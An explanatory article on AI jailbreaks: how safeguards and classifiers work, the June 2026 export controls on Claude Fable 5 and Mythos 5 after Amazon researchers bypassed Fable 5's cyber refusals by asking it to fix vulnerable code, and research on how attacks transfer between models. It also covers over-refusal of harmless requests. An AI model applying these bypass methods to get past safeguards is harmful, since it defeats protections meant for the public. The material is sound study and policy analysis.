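# Jailbreak transfer between AI models and restrictions on a single model

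## Jailbreaks, safeguards and restrictions on named models

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, which are everything that keeps the model from giving harmful help. Jailbreaks have existed since the first public chatbots, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the early systems as trivial to break. Some jailbreaks work on several models, and some of what they extract is also available from other models without a jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) by Anthropic, the models' developer. Whether restricting specific models in this way leaves attackers worse off depends largely on what other models can and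 will do.

### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input text (the prompt) into an output text. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting an enormous body of text. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, and some of the useful knowledge is also dangerous. For example, the chemistry that helps a student also applies to explosives. Developers can filter some harmful material out of the training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes filtering as effective against some capabilities but costly and error-prone on datasets of this size.

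Models learn to refuse later, in post-training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method as fine-tuning the model (training it further) on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares plain fine-tuning on example answers with fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and with preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

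The model learns from all this partly about substance and partly about wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions that share a verb, "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that associates the word "shoot" with refusal will refuse the second question too, an error that researchers call over-refusal. The opposite error, which matters more here, occurs when a harmful request contains none of the cues that the model has learned to react to, and the model answers it.

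Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, trace this brittleness to the habit of training models to judge the user's apparent intent. The same information can then fall on either side of the line depending on how the user asks for it. Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, scores the answer instead. During reinforcement learning each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

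*r* = *h* × *s*

A detailed answer to a dangerous question might have *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, so it scores 0. A refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative might have *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, so it scores 0.5. This scoring rewards the model for giving whatever help is safe.

Neither approach deletes what the model knows. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains that a model's capability limits the help it could give, and its guardrails determine how much of that help it does give. Jailbreaks obtain help that the model can give but its guardrails are meant to withhold. CNAS explains that training uses a finite set of examples to approximate the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, so the model will misjudge some requests. Developers reduce these errors with adversarial training, in which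 they collect attacks and train the model to withstand them. But they can only train against attacks they already have, so attackers keep finding new ones.

### Classifiers, monitoring and the hosted service

Because refusal training is imperfect, developers of the most capable models add further layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the usual layers: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of misuse. Security engineers call this defence in depth. An attacker then has to get past several systems, which may not share the same weaknesses.

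A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one in unusual detail. The company writes rules on what is and isn't allowed, generates artificial training examples from them, and trains the classifiers on those examples. The resulting system has two stages. The first screens all traffic with a test of the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while answering), which takes very little compute. Flagged exchanges go to a stronger classifier that uses more compute and examines the question and answer together, because an answer that looks innocent by itself may be plainly harmful next to the question. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there leads to a closer check, not a refusal.

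When the final stage flags an exchange, the provider can block it or send it to another model. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 describes the second option, in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The provider also sets the threshold for flagging. Much of cybersecurity and biology is dual use, meaning that the same request can serve a defender or an attacker, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so as to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls the probably harmless requests it blocks the safety margin.

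Monitoring can detect attacks that a check on one exchange would miss, such as a harmful task split into ordinary-looking steps and spread over days. Providers have to keep and search records to find such patterns, which is why Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on its most capable models. The provider can then close accounts or train a new classifier on the attack. Access rules add another safeguard by limiting who may use a model or some of its abilities.

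Most of these layers sit outside the weights, in the provider's service. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 is the general release and carries extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 has relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners, so a prompt that fails on one may succeed on the other. Safeguards can also differ between customers of the same product. OpenAI, for example, applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. Safeguards also change over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. A provider can loosen or tighten such a block without changing the weights. A claim that someone "jailbroke the model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the product, its safeguards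 and the date.

All of this assumes a hosted model, which runs only on its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor, change or cut off access. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's parameters. Whoever runs the model can choose whether to add classifiers and can train away its refusals. The developer cannot recall existing copies or force a correction on them. Companies also offer open-weight models as hosted services with their own filters, but shutting down such a service does not affect downloaded copies.

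### What counts as a jailbreak, and how researchers count them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines jailbreaking as submitting prompts designed to bypass safeguards and make an AI system produce harmful content. Under this definition, altering the weights of an open model is not a jailbreak, and neither is asking a model a harmful question that it simply answers. An Anthropic spokesperson gave SecurityWeek a narrower definition, saying that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and also provide meaningful assistance. This would exclude a prompt that only elicits mildly forbidden content.

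A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few. CNAS also uses "universal" for techniques that may work across unrelated domains. Anthropic adds a category of minor jailbreaks, which reach only the safety margin and so unblock things that were probably harmless anyway. "Universal" refers to the range of requests a technique unblocks on a given model, so both universal and narrow jailbreaks may work on one model or several.

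The usual measure of how well an attack works is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a specified judge. These rates are hard to compare unless they were measured under the same conditions, including the number of tries per request. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the same attack could appear in one paper at 5% and in another at 40%.

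The judge matters about as much. It may be a human expert, a search for stock refusal phrases, or, as in Yuan and colleagues' work, a second language model with a written rubric. *Guardrails Under Test* describes "hedged compliance", in which the model opens with a refusal and then supplies the full content. A judge that looks for apologies will wrongly score this as a failed attack. The opposite mistake is to count a confident but wrong answer as a success, even though it would not help an attacker.

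"Model generation" can mean successive releases from one developer, such as Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, or models released at different times by different developers. The distinction matters when comparing jailbreaks over time because a developer's newer releases may inherit training data and safety methods from earlier ones, so weaknesses and fixes can carry over. There is less reason to expect this between models from different developers.

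### Attack transfer, output equivalence and capability ceiling

People who say that a jailbreak "also works on other models" may mean any of several things, none of which implies another. Attack transfer means that a jailbreak developed on one model also works on another. Output equivalence means that another model can produce the same harmful result, with or without a jailbreak. A shared capability ceiling means that the hardest task each model can do without its safeguards is the same.

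Suppose a newspaper runs a daily prize crossword, and some AI developers train their models not to solve it, to keep the contest fair. A user of a model called Elm discovers that it will solve the puzzle if she disguises the clues as a vocabulary exercise. This trick gets her a correct solution to Tuesday's crossword, which is of medium difficulty and has many clues about opera. She then tries three other models.

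| Model | Does the trick get past its safeguards? | Can it solve Tuesday's crossword? | Hardest crossword it can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | Yes | Yes | Expert |
| Birch | Yes | No, it fills in wrong words | Easy |
| Cedar | It has none, and answers a plain request | Yes | Medium |
| Oak | No | No, it knows too little about opera | Expert |

The attack transfers from Elm to Birch, but Birch's solution is worthless, and the hardest puzzles Birch can solve are far easier than those Elm can solve. Cedar gives the same output as Elm for Tuesday's puzzle, but this is not transfer, because Cedar had no safeguard to defeat. Cedar would still fail on the expert crossword that Elm can solve. Oak matches Elm on the hardest puzzles but resists the attack. Even with its safeguards off, a gap in its knowledge would keep it from solving this particular crossword.

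The three properties are somewhat correlated, since a model with a higher ceiling can usually do most of what a weaker one can, but each needs its own evidence. To show attack transfer, a researcher runs the same attack on a second model and counts the successes. To show output equivalence, the researcher must get the same result from the second model by any means, including simply asking, and check that it is correct. Comparing ceilings requires tests without safeguards, so Anthropic uses Mythos 5, not Fable 5, to measure underlying capability. A jailbroken model's output gives only a lower bound on its ceiling, because some attacks make the model worse at the task, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax.

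### Restricting a named model

A model-specific restriction is a legal or administrative limit on a named model or product. It might bar certain groups of people from using the model, require proof of identity, or withdraw the model from the public. The alternative is a capability-based rule, which applies to any model able to do specified dangerous things. Naming a model makes the restriction's scope clear, but excludes equally capable models from rivals and may exclude later releases from the same developer.

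A restriction on a named model works only where someone can enforce it. *Guardrails Under Test* observes that a government can restrict a hosted model because the model runs in one place under one operator, who can withdraw access. Governments have no comparable control over an open-weight model after it is published. Hosted models are therefore the easiest to restrict, and they may already have classifiers and monitoring.

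Restricting one model prevents misuse only if no other available model will produce the same output. In the crossword example, an order against Elm does not protect Tuesday's contest, because Cedar will solve that puzzle for anyone who asks. The order does protect the expert contest, because Elm was the only model that would solve that crossword for an outsider. This protection lasts as long as Oak's safeguards hold and nobody releases a stronger Cedar. The trick also works on Birch, but that makes no difference to either contest.

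## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 is the main example so far of a restriction on named models. It was also the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The controls lasted 18 days and covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request.

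| Dates in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 | Customers with access to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Vetted partners | General public |
| 12–26 June | None | None | General public |
| 26–30 June | None | Approved US organisations | General public |
| From 1 July | General public, with a new classifier | Approved US organisations at first | General public |

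### One model, two products

Anthropic released both products on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to everyone, and Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and patch software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). The two products share the same weights, so the more of Fable 5's safeguards a jailbreak defeats, the more of Mythos 5's ability it gives access to.

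A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody objected. But relations between the two were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a Glasswing list of 111 that officials had approved. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

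### What the Amazon researchers did

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and its main cloud provider, tested Fable 5 in the days after launch and wrote up a way around the safeguards. The most detailed outside description of their paper comes from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability-disclosure specialist who read it at Anthropic's request, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and turned the output into scripts that tested the patches through several manual steps.

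Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that this could help an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the patch shows where the flaw is. Moussouris thinks that finding, fixing and testing are ordinary defensive work and that the researchers did not bypass a guardrail.

Anthropic's account is similar but became more specific over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, mentions only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since a test of a patch often has to trigger the original flaw, but neither account makes this clear. Anthropic classed the technique as a minor jailbreak that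 reached only the safety margin, and reported that older and rival models could do the same tasks.

Officials described a much more serious problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Sources told Axios that Amazon had accessed "portions" of Mythos. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos itself. A White House official told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof".

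The narrower description seems better supported. Moussouris had read the paper and could list the steps. Kahn also concludes that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, which is to autonomously find several vulnerabilities and chain them into a working attack. Still, Moussouris came to the paper through Anthropic and campaigned against the controls. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials, but the published accounts do not describe what those companies had found.

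### From the first call to the shutdown

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with the White House on Thursday 11 June. Herrera and Nolan's sources say it came up by chance on a call about something else, and officials then referred Jassy to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was answering a request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models were a concern.

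Senior officials met on Friday and then pressed Anthropic to act. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials and argued that a specific bypass did not pose the same risk as a broad one. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, later said Amodei had refused the administration's request. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

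The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred only foreign nationals, but because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

An administration official told Axios that the government left other models alone because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. The official added that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. By this account, the government was applying a capability threshold, although the letter named specific products.

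### The legal form of the order

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get an individually validated licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

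The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. It therefore applied to a Canadian in California on a temporary work visa just as it did to a user in Toronto, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The firm knows of no precedent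 for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

It is unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department might point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers so that it gains some of that model's ability, but considers the argument strained. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

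Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the process before a House committee in July. He testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called, and said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

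### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

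Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. This order makes some sense because Mythos 5's main protection is the restriction on who may use it, and the government now controlled the list of permitted users. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so it depended on its classifiers.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew all the controls in the June 12 letter, citing an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services the next day. Lutnick did not say what had changed the assessment, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

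### The new classifier and its cost

The most visible change was a new safety classifier for Fable 5. Anthropic worked with the government to train it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Some information may still get through in a very small fraction of cases, but Anthropic believes it would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it gives little indication of how the classifier would perform against others.

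Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The change stops Fable 5 from doing the task, but users may still be able to get it done through Opus 4.8.

The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic warned that some of this work would fall back to Opus 4.8 in the near term. Its announcement gives no figure for the increase. Some increase was likely, because a request to repair a bug looks much the same whether it comes from the code's owner or from someone looking for flaws in it. Moussouris had warned before the fix that any attempt to remove the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders.

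Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Commerce issued the order.

The company made four commitments to the government alongside the new classifier:

- Officials get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping them run the tests.
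- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard.

Separately, it opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

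### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of customers at the government's request. The same limits applied to two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that roughly 20 customers had been approved by then.

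As far as public accounts show, no jailbreak prompted the White House's request to OpenAI. A source told CNN that the White House was concerned about the model's advanced capabilities (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes tests on two web browsers in which the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the limited release as a short-term step but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default".

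OpenAI had received a request, not a licensing order like Anthropic's, and it called its participation voluntary. It was still under some pressure, given what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration approved a broad release on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

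### Later restrictions, to December 2026

Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary testing route in the president's 2 June executive order. The White House finalised a framework for that testing in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

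Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule that Commerce issued in November, but the rule covers advanced chips and servers, not a named model. By early December there was no public sign of a second export-control order against a particular model, and Anthropic had released two successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. However, is-informed letters are private, so a second order could exist.

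## When an attack made for one model works on another

Researchers have measured attack transfer since 2023, and their reported rates range from almost zero to nearly 90%. The rates vary partly because transfer depends heavily on the type of attack and the pair of models, and partly because papers use "transfer rate" for several different quantities.

### The transfer rate

The transfer rate from a source model to a target model is the share of attacks successful on the source that also succeed on the target. If *S* is the set of attacks that work on the source and *T* the set that work on the target, then

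transfer rate = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S*|

The transfer rate divides the number of attacks that work on both models by the number that work on the source model. The target model's raw attack success rate instead divides the number that work on the target by the number tried, including those that failed on the source.

Suppose a researcher runs 200 attacks on Elm and Birch, two of the imaginary models from the crossword example. Eighty work on Elm, 50 work on Birch, and 40 work on both. The success rate on Birch is 50/200, or 25%, but the transfer rate from Elm to Birch is 40/80, or 50%. The transfer rate depends on the direction, and from Birch to Elm it is 40/50, or 80%. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, the transfer rate from Elm to Birch would be about 25%, the same as the success rate of all 200 attacks on Birch.

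The same experiment can produce very different transfer rates, depending on the judge and on which attacks the researcher includes:

| Attacks included | Judge | Work on Elm | Also work on Birch | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | Strict | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| All 200 | Lenient | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Machine-made strings only | Strict | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Role-play prompts only | Strict | 50 | 37 | 74% |

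The lenient judge counts any answer without a refusal as a success, including vague and useless answers from both models. The last two rows split the 80 strict successes by type of attack, and the overall figure of 50% doesn't describe either type well.

Real judges can be off by this much. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to estimate their models' average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts at 52.8%. After checking a sample of its labels by hand, they corrected the rate to 27.8%.

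The target, like Cedar in the crossword example, may also answer some harmful requests without any attack, which can look like transfer. Some researchers correct for this by subtracting the success rate of the plain requests from the attack's success rate.

### Strings found by automatic search

The idea that jailbreaks transfer owes much to Zou, Wang and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string of text, often gibberish, that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The search needs access to the model's weights, so the researchers ran it on open models, mainly Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried the strings on closed ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) gives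 the reported success rates as over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1 and over 85% on GPT-3.5. If this held generally, an attacker could develop a jailbreak in private on a downloaded model and use it successfully on a hosted one at the first try.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested transfer on 13 open models. They made three strings with each of the best combinations of source models from the 2023 work, then measured how much adding each string to a request raised the attack's success rate on a target. The strings worked on some targets, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, and failed on many others. Two other automatic attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, gave similarly patchy results.

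Whether strings transferred was most clearly related to how developers had taught the models to refuse. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimisation for safety, and on all six the average gain from the transferred strings was close to zero. The other seven, which had only been fine-tuned on example answers, refused plain harmful requests but were much easier to break with a string. Strings did not reliably transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Part of the reason is that these models were hard to break even with strings made directly on them. On the larger one, such strings raised the attack success rate by an average of only 4 points.

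Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment under its original conditions and got similar results on the four models that both studies covered. They conclude that the studies disagree because theirs included more models with stronger safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human preferences, and the 2023 strings worked on both. Meade and colleagues put little weight on their own tests of those two models, since OpenAI might have patched them or added filters in the meantime.

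Images seem to transfer even less well than strings. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to break models that accept pictures as well as text. The images worked on the models they were optimised against but hardly ever on others, apart from partial transfer between near-copies of the same model.

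A newer method has had more success with multimodal models. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports attacks developed on Qwen3-VL-8B that also work on InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The method uses two extra classifiers to steer the search towards attacks that also work on other models. Removing one of them cut the success rate by 31 percentage points on InternVL and 23 on Gemma, so the full method must have succeeded at least 31% and 23% of the time on those models. Removing either classifier slightly raised success on Qwen, so the search apparently has to give up a little effectiveness on the source model to find attacks that transfer.

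### Predicting transfer from strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to predict which attacks would transfer. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks, and collected ten answers to each attack from each model. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much specific help it gave with the original request.

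The researchers defined an attack's *strength* on a model as its average score over the ten answers, and its *success* as the highest of the ten scores. An attack that gets full help in three answers and none in the other seven has a strength of 0.3 and a success of 1. They used strength on the source model to predict success on the target, counting a success of 0.5 or more as a break.

Their measure of similarity compares how two models organise ordinary text. It works as follows:

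1. Feed both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts, and record each model's internal activations at the end of each prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers.
2. For each prompt, find the 100 other prompts whose activations are closest to it in that model.
3. Divide the number of neighbour links that both models have by the number that at least one of them has.

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, they have 50 of 150 links in common, so their similarity is 0.33. Few pairs in the study scored above 0.5. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure should not reflect whether the models refuse the same things.

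The researchers used AUROC to measure how well an attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that broke the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Strength predicted success better when the two models were more similar. High similarity seems to be sufficient for good prediction but not necessary, because no highly similar pair had weak transfer by this measure, while some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity was more closely related to prediction quality among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

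AUROC measures whether the attacks are ranked in the right order, not how many of them work. If only five of 10,000 attacks broke the target, and those five were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be almost 1 even if thousands of others had worked on the source and failed on the target. The researchers also chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably inflates the result somewhat.

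### What the distillation experiment adds

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have some other cause, such as shared safety data. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make pairs of models more alike to see whether transfer increased. They used distillation, training a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the student's own earlier refusals of harmful requests, so that it would keep refusing them, but none of the teacher's responses to such requests.

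In all three pairs of models tested, similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, came from training Qwen-2.5 14B (the student) to imitate Gemma-2 27B (the teacher). After training, attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. This was true of both the fixed collection of known jailbreaks and new strings optimised on the student.

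The result for the fixed collection is weaker evidence than it looks. Distillation did not change the teacher, so each known attack worked on it exactly as well as before. Distillation changed which attacks counted as strong on the student. The student may have come to share the teacher's weaknesses, or it may have become harder to break in general, so that only the most widely effective attacks still passed the threshold. The new strings are a better test because the researchers made them from scratch on the student before and after distillation. Strings made on the distilled student transferred better in every comparison.

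Even so, the student had also learned the teacher's answering style, which might help an attack transfer without any deeper similarity. The gains in transfer also did not closely follow the gains in similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer. The experiment is good evidence that training one model to imitate another increases transfer, but weaker evidence that internal similarity is the reason.

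Vicuna's training data may also help explain the high transfer rates of 2023. Its developers used conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so the model was already a rough imitation of GPT-3.5 when Zou and colleagues developed their attacks on it.

### Safety training or internal representations?

An older explanation, from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023), is that jailbreaks work because safety training fails to generalise. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. On this view, attacks transfer because different developers' safety training leaves similar gaps.

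Angell and colleagues think this is incomplete. In their experiments, jailbreaks transferred better between models that were more similar on harmless text, and transfer increased after training that contained nothing about what the teacher model refuses. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, which better refusal training may not fix, and they recommend external classifiers instead.

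The two explanations are compatible. Safety training can only teach a model to refuse based on distinctions it already makes, so two models that organise text the same way may well end up with the same gaps. Meade and colleagues' results suggest that safety training still matters a great deal, since models trained with preference optimisation were almost completely resistant to transferred strings.

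Chang and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They started with models that other researchers had pre-trained on 25 different collections of text, with three separate runs per collection. They gave each run the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models of 1 billion parameters. They then looked at prompts that got past a model's refusals at least nine times in ten, and checked how often the same prompts did so on a second model:

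- 75.0% of the time if the two models came from the same pre-training run
- 60.9% if they came from separate runs on the same text
- 58.7% if they came from runs on different text

These are transfer rates as defined above, but with a demanding threshold for success. Even the first figure is well below 100%, partly because 20 answers per prompt is a noisy sample. Most of the drop comes from a new pre-training run, even when the text and the safety training stay the same. Replacing the safety data with a different public set left the gap between runs almost unchanged.

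In a further experiment, the researchers changed one internal number per prompt in a model. This number measures how far the model's activations point in a direction associated with refusal. Replacing it with the value from a model trained in another run closed about half of the gap between the two models' patterns of weakness. The result supports the view that internal representations matter, and this method, unlike distillation, does not also change the model's style of answering. But the models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment covered only one collection of text.

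### From open models to proprietary ones

The most relevant question for restrictions on hosted models is whether attacks developed on downloadable models also work on hosted ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some of the most recent figures in *JailBound*. They generated jailbreak prompts for 169 combinations of risk, setting and type of attack, optimised them on the open model Qwen2.5-14B, and ran the resulting prompts on other models. The attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Wu and colleagues call these transfer success rates, but the figures are raw success rates on each target model, because they count every attack, including those that failed on Qwen.

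For the open targets, it is possible to compare these rates with those of the same prompts before optimisation:

| Target | Before optimisation | After optimisation on Qwen2.5-14B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 20.3 |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 23.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 25.2 |
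| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7% | 43.9% | 28.2 |

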